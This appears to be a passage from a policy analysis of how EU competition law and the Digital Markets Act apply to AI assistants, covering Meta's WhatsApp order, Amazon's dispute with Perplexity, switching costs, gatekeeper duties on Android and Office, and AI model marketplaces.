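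Meta appealed the interim order to the General Court in August, but the appeal does not by itself suspend it. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, notes that the Commission had used its power to issue interim orders only once before under current EU competition law. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law.

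Much may depend on whether refusing rivals access to WhatsApp can be an abuse even if they don't need it. ChatGPT grew mainly through its own app and website, so Meta can plausibly argue that rivals don't need WhatsApp. But the Court of Justice ruled in *Android Auto* in 2025 that if a dominant company has designed a platform for other companies to use as well, refusing access can be an abuse even when rivals could do business without it. In that case, Google had refused to let an app for finding car chargers work on its in-car system. Meta had already opened WhatsApp to AI companies, so its position looks weak. The judgment also allows the platform's owner to ask for appropriate payment where justified, so Meta may do better to argue for a lower fee than for a ban.

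The Autorité takes the Meta cases as evidence that competition authorities can act quickly. Italy intervened about ten weeks after Meta announced its terms, and the Commission after nearly eight months.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has blocked agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity. Its dispute with Perplexity concerns Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. A passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

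Amazon complained that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon argued that it needs to know which visitors are agents to protect customers' data and stop agents from degrading the service. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising revenue and promote its own AI tools, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026).

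Amazon sued Perplexity in California under laws against unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's shop, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The injunction was on hold when the Autorité adopted its opinion.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the injunction aside on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court rejected its latest attempt to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block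 Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

The ruling concerns computer access, not competition law, and it does not require Amazon to make its shop work with Comet. An EU competition claim against Amazon would probably be harder to win than the one against Meta. Amazon built its shop for buyers and sellers and never opened it to rival agents, so a court might require proof that access was indispensable.

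Amazon also has a better justification than Meta, since an agent that can spend a customer's money poses an obvious security risk. But that risk is a better reason to make agents identify themselves and follow rules than to ban them. Some shopping sites already instruct visiting agents to read and comply with their terms of sale.

### What users lose when they switch

Users of agents can also become locked in. The risk is smaller for the many individuals and businesses that use several agents at once, for instance because a specialised agent does a particular job better than a general one. But the Autorité points out that people who use two agents cannot necessarily replace one with the other.

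Users who switch agents lose their conversation history and the "projects" that store their working instructions. An agent uses its memory of earlier conversations to give more suitable answers, so a new one starts at a disadvantage. A business may also have to retrain its staff, connect the new agent to its software and accept a temporary fall in productivity. Security approvals, data-governance rules and multi-year contracts can make switching even harder.

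The Autorité does not estimate how many people these obstacles deter from switching agents. Claude's rapid growth in the United States suggests that they do not stop people from trying another agent, but many of those people may have kept the old one as well. Switching will probably become harder as agents store more information about their users. The obstacles would also matter more if people came to rely on a single agent to reach most other services.

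Some companies have made switching easier. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old agent. The agent replies with what it has learned about them, and they copy the reply into Claude. Gemini has offered a very similar tool in France since early May.

The Autorité finds these tools useful but insufficient. Not every company offers one, and the company losing a user could instruct its agent to refuse the request. They also help only people who switch completely. Someone who uses both Claude and ChatGPT would have to keep repeating the transfer to keep both up to date. The old agent writes the reply, so the user receives a summary of the information it has rather than the original conversations.

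In its fifth recommendation, the Autorité invites companies to adopt technical and contractual terms that help other companies' agents work with the services of vertically integrated groups. It suggests complete, up-to-date documentation and software specifications that let outsiders build and maintain connections. It also wants users to be able to move between agents without significant loss of information or functions.

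The recommendation does not specify how much loss is significant. It also does not require equal access for built-in and outside agents, although one respondent argued that real interoperability depends on it. The Autorité cannot enforce the recommendation, and companies have little reason to follow all of it. Anthropic and Google built import tools because these bring in new users, but they would gain much less from helping users leave. Microsoft has no obvious commercial reason to let a rival's agent work as well in Word as Copilot does.

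## What the Digital Markets Act covers and what it leaves out

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) can force some companies to do what the Autorité can only recommend. Google, for example, has until August 2027 to give rival assistants access to 11 Android functions that Gemini can use. But the DMA applies only to certain kinds of service, and office software is not among them.

### Duties without proof of harm

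Under the DMA, the European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular "core platform service". The company then has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties. Unlike in an abuse case under Article 102, the Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm, and the company cannot excuse a breach by showing that users benefit from it. Only the Commission can designate and fine gatekeepers under the DMA, but national authorities can still apply competition law to the same conduct.

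Article 3 presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- **Size:** it had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it provides the same core platform service in at least three member states.
- **Users:** that service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
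- **Duration:** the service passed both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

A company can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after a market investigation.

When the Autorité published its 2026 opinion, the Commission had not designated any AI service, and it does not appear to have designated one since. It could do so without a new law, because the DMA's ten kinds of core platform service include virtual assistants, defined as software that handles requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that only writes answers may fall outside this definition, but one that opens Spotify or searches Booking.com seems to fit it. A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offer applications through it, so it comes closer to the DMA's business-user threshold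 as more developers do so.

ChatGPT could also qualify as a search engine under the Digital Markets Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on illegal content and other risks to users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users at 159.1 million. The two laws define a search engine almost identically, but designation under one does not automatically lead to designation under the other. OpenAI announced only in October 2025 that ChatGPT had passed 45 million EU users. If the Commission counted search users alone, ChatGPT could not meet the three-year condition before the end of 2027.

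### What gatekeepers must do

These are the duties that matter most for AI assistants:

| Article | Duty | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 5(8) | Not to make people sign up for another of the gatekeeper's core platform services in order to use a designated one | All designated services, if the other service is also designated or passes the user thresholds |
| 6(3) | To let users easily uninstall apps and change defaults that steer them to the gatekeeper's products | Apps on operating systems; defaults on operating systems, virtual assistants and browsers |
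| 6(5) | Not to rank its own products above similar ones from other companies | Search engines, online marketplaces, app stores, social networks, video platforms and virtual assistants |
| 6(6) | Not to restrict switching between apps and services that people reach through the designated service | All designated services |
| 6(7) | To give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features as its own services | Mainly operating systems and virtual assistants |
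| 6(9) | To let users transfer their data, continuously and in real time | All designated services |
| 6(10) | To give business users the data that they and their customers generate | All designated services |
| 6(11) | To share anonymised search data with rival search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | Search engines |

While no assistant is designated, some of these duties do little for AI users. Article 6(5) would suit an assistant that recommends products, because the DMA's definition of ranking applies even when the user sees only one result. But Google has to follow that rule in Gemini's answers only if Gemini forms part of a designated service, such as Google's search engine. Article 6(9) helps users take their data out of Android, but it does not oblige OpenAI to hand over a user's ChatGPT conversations.

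### An assistant built into a phone

The DMA helps rival assistants most on phones, because the Commission has designated both Android and Apple's iOS. Under Article 6(3), Google must let users uninstall Gemini and make another assistant the default. It may prevent uninstallation only if the software is essential to the device and no other company could technically offer it as a separate product, which Google would struggle to show for an assistant.

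But a gatekeeper has to show users a list of alternative assistants only if the Commission has designated the gatekeeper's own assistant. A new Android phone can therefore start with Gemini as the default and leave its owner to find the setting to change it. This is a serious gap if people tend to keep whatever comes installed on their phone, as the Commission found in *Google Android*.

If Google made manufacturers install Gemini to get the Play Store, the main remedy would still be a tying case under Article 102 TFEU. Article 5(8) of the Digital Markets Act prohibits compulsory sign-up rather than preinstallation, and it would apply only if Gemini counted as a core platform service and passed the user thresholds.

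Article 6(7) should help a rival assistant work as well as Gemini once a user has chosen it. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do to comply. It had six months to finish, and it consulted companies on draft measures in April (European Commission, 2026). It adopted the final decision on 16 July, the day before the Autorité adopted its opinion. The aim is to give rival AI services equal access to Android features, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

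The decision covers 11 features relevant to AI services. According to BTW Media, they include voice activation, information about what is happening on the device, the ability to act across apps, and AI models that run on the phone. Most of the changes must be in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. Several complaints the Autorité heard about wake words and access to phone functions should therefore have a legal remedy on Android. The measures do not bind Apple, although Article 6(7) also applies to iOS.

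Google will keep some control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that five features are now "restricted", so an assistant needs certification under a scheme Google runs. (The article counts 12 features where the Commission counts 11.) It criticises this for bringing back discretion that the April draft had ruled out.

Some checks are reasonable for assistants that can act across apps, and the DMA allows a gatekeeper to protect the integrity of its system if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. But Google competes with the companies it will certify, and a slow or vague procedure could hold them back as much as a refusal would.

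### Search data for AI chatbots

The Commission also told Google how to share search data under Article 6(11). An AI agent often queries a search engine and bases its answer on the results, so the quality of the results affects the answer. Google can improve its results by observing what billions of people search for and click on, which a new company cannot do.

AI chatbots may receive the data if they offer search functions. The text of Article 6(11) did not settle this, because it mentions only search engines. BTW Media explains that Google must supply anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, but not its algorithms, and that recipients may use the data only to develop and improve search services. A company presumably could not use it to train a model for unrelated tasks such as programming.

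Google is due to begin sharing the data in January 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026), and the measures include a formula for setting a fair price. Google can challenge both decisions in court. Nobody can say how much the data will improve rivals' answers until they have used it, and it will not help them get onto phones or into office software.

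### An assistant built into office software

The DMA covers Microsoft's Copilot only in part. The Commission has designated Windows, so users must be able to uninstall a separate Copilot app from it. But office suites are not on the list of core platform services. Article 6(3) lets users uninstall Word, but it does not entitle them to remove Copilot from within Word. Article 6(7) gives rival assistants access to Windows features, but to edit documents as Copilot does, they mostly need access to Word's functions.

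An online office suite is arguably a cloud computing service, which is on the list, since companies commonly describe software rented over the internet as a cloud service. However, the Commission would first have to designate Microsoft for that service, and its current investigation of Microsoft concerns Azure, which provides computing power and related tools. For now, a rival that objects to how Microsoft packages Copilot with its suite, or to the rival's own access to Word, has to rely on competition law in the EU.

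This leaves business users least protected where the Autorité's respondents were particularly worried. To add office suites to the list, the Commission would have to propose a change in the law to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The DMA gives rival assistants no clear right to use WhatsApp, even though WhatsApp is a designated messaging service. Article 7 requires Meta to let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp, so that people can write to friends who use a different app. A conversation with ChatGPT is not communication between people, so OpenAI could not easily use Article 7 to put ChatGPT into WhatsApp.

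Article 6(12) requires fair terms of access for business users, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. Article 5(8) would be relevant if Meta made people register for Meta AI, but it does not cover the exclusion of another provider's assistant.

Part of Article 6(7) is more promising. It lets companies that offer services "together with, or in support of" a core platform service access the features the gatekeeper uses for its own such services. A rival could argue that Meta AI is provided together with WhatsApp, and that other assistants must have the same access. Meta would answer that the article concerns operating systems and devices, not access to another company's messaging users.

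The Commission did not test that argument. It based its interim order on competition law, which required it to prove more than a clear DMA duty would have.

### Marketplaces for AI models

The Autorité has focused its own requests for designation on a different service, MaaS marketplaces. In 2024 it asked the Commission to watch their growth and consider designating the companies that run them. It repeated the request in 2026 because several large companies that offer agents also control the models that rival agents depend on.

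The opinion lists where customers could find the main models on 1 June 2026. For the models that are not open-weight, the three largest marketplaces compare as follows:

| Model (developer) | Amazon Bedrock | Google Model Garden | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (Amazon) | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | Yes | No | Yes |
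| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | No | Yes | Yes |

Every developer without a marketplace of its own sells through at least two of the three marketplaces. Where a developer is missing from one, it may have chosen not to sell there rather than been refused, but the list does not give the reason. Amazon and Google sell Nova and Gemini only through their own marketplaces. Fair access to marketplaces would not change that, because Google would have the right to offer Gemini on Bedrock but no obligation to do so. The list is therefore little evidence that marketplaces exclude independent developers, though it does not show prices, contract terms or how prominently each marketplace displays a model.

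The Commission has moved towards designating the clouds that contain these marketplaces as gatekeepers. On 18 November 2025 it opened market investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure. On 25 June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both should be designated, as the two largest cloud services in the EU, although neither meets the thresholds. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported this preliminary view, but its headline suggests a final decision.

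The European Commission's preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act was based partly on AI. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the Commission found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when companies choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure kept much of the business that demand for AI created. It also cited lock-in and high switching costs.

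The final decision has taken longer than expected. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission had a draft ready. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources expected the designation but that the Commission had not confirmed it.

Even designation would give the Autorité only part of what it wants. In its third recommendation, it asks for guaranteed access to model-as-a-service marketplaces and fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory visibility on them. If the Commission designated Bedrock only as part of a cloud service, Article 6(5) would not stop Amazon from listing its own Nova models above Claude, because the DMA's definition of ranking excludes cloud services. The duty to offer fair terms of access also excludes them. Customers would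 benefit mainly from the rules on switching and data.

The Autorité therefore wants the Commission to address access and visibility in a further market investigation, which examines whether the DMA's duties work for cloud services. The investigation could have practical results without a new law, because the DMA allows the Commission to extend some duties from one listed service to another. Dobler (2026) reported on 30 November in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* that the Commission wanted to impose additional duties on AWS and Azure.

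### Whether to extend the DMA to AI

The Autorité is cautious about new rules, except for marketplaces. Its first recommendation is to apply the existing rules fully. If AI agents create problems that these rules do not solve, it prefers guidelines, or consultations modelled on the DMA's specification proceedings. It wants any new legislation to come from the EU rather than France. Most respondents to its consultation agreed, partly because legislation takes so long that agents might have changed by the time it applied.

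Its second recommendation is that competition authorities watch large companies' investments in and partnerships with rival agent makers. They should also check whether users can really replace a built-in agent and how agents choose the services they recommend.

In a working document of 28 April 2026 for its review of the DMA, the Commission stated that several duties already apply to certain AI technologies and that it had discussed them with gatekeepers. It added that it would pay particular attention to whether to designate AI services such as virtual assistants, or to update the duties.

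Google and Apple oppose more intervention. When the Commission opened the Android proceedings, Google argued that Android was already open and that further rules would endanger privacy, security and innovation. Apple has called for the DMA to be repealed. In 2024 it withheld Apple Intelligence from iPhones in the EU, citing the DMA's interoperability rules, and released it there in spring 2025.

The 2026 opinion offers some support for the complaint about delays. Companies often launch shopping agents in the United States first, and some French respondents had to disguise their location with virtual private networks to test them. The Autorité attributes the US-first launches partly to regulation and partly to the companies behind the agents being American. Apple's delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because Apple decided when to launch and had an interest in making the DMA look harmful.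 Still, a temporary delay deprives users of a product, and the Commission should count that as a harm.

ICLE's warning against acting too early applies more strongly to the DMA than to competition law. In an abuse case, a company can point to the growth of ChatGPT and Claude to argue that its conduct doesn't harm rivals, but a gatekeeper designated under the DMA has to comply whether or not such harm is likely. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, it would also impose costs on OpenAI, which has done most to challenge Google.

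But this objection is much weaker against the Android decision. Google's control of Android is long established, and the duty to open it does not depend on predicting who will lead in AI. The Commission also took less than six months to specify what Google must do, a small fraction of the time that *Google Android* took. Designating Gemini would go further by requiring a list of alternative assistants and prohibiting Gemini from favouring Google's products in its recommendations. The case for designation depends on evidence that the Autorité did not collect, such as how many Android users replace Gemini and how often Gemini recommends Google's services over better ones.

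The Autorité's preference for guidelines is harder to defend for office software. Guidelines can clarify an existing duty, but the DMA imposes none on Microsoft for how it builds Copilot into Word. If a competition case proved too slow, the EU would have to change the law or find a convincing way to treat the office suite as a cloud service.
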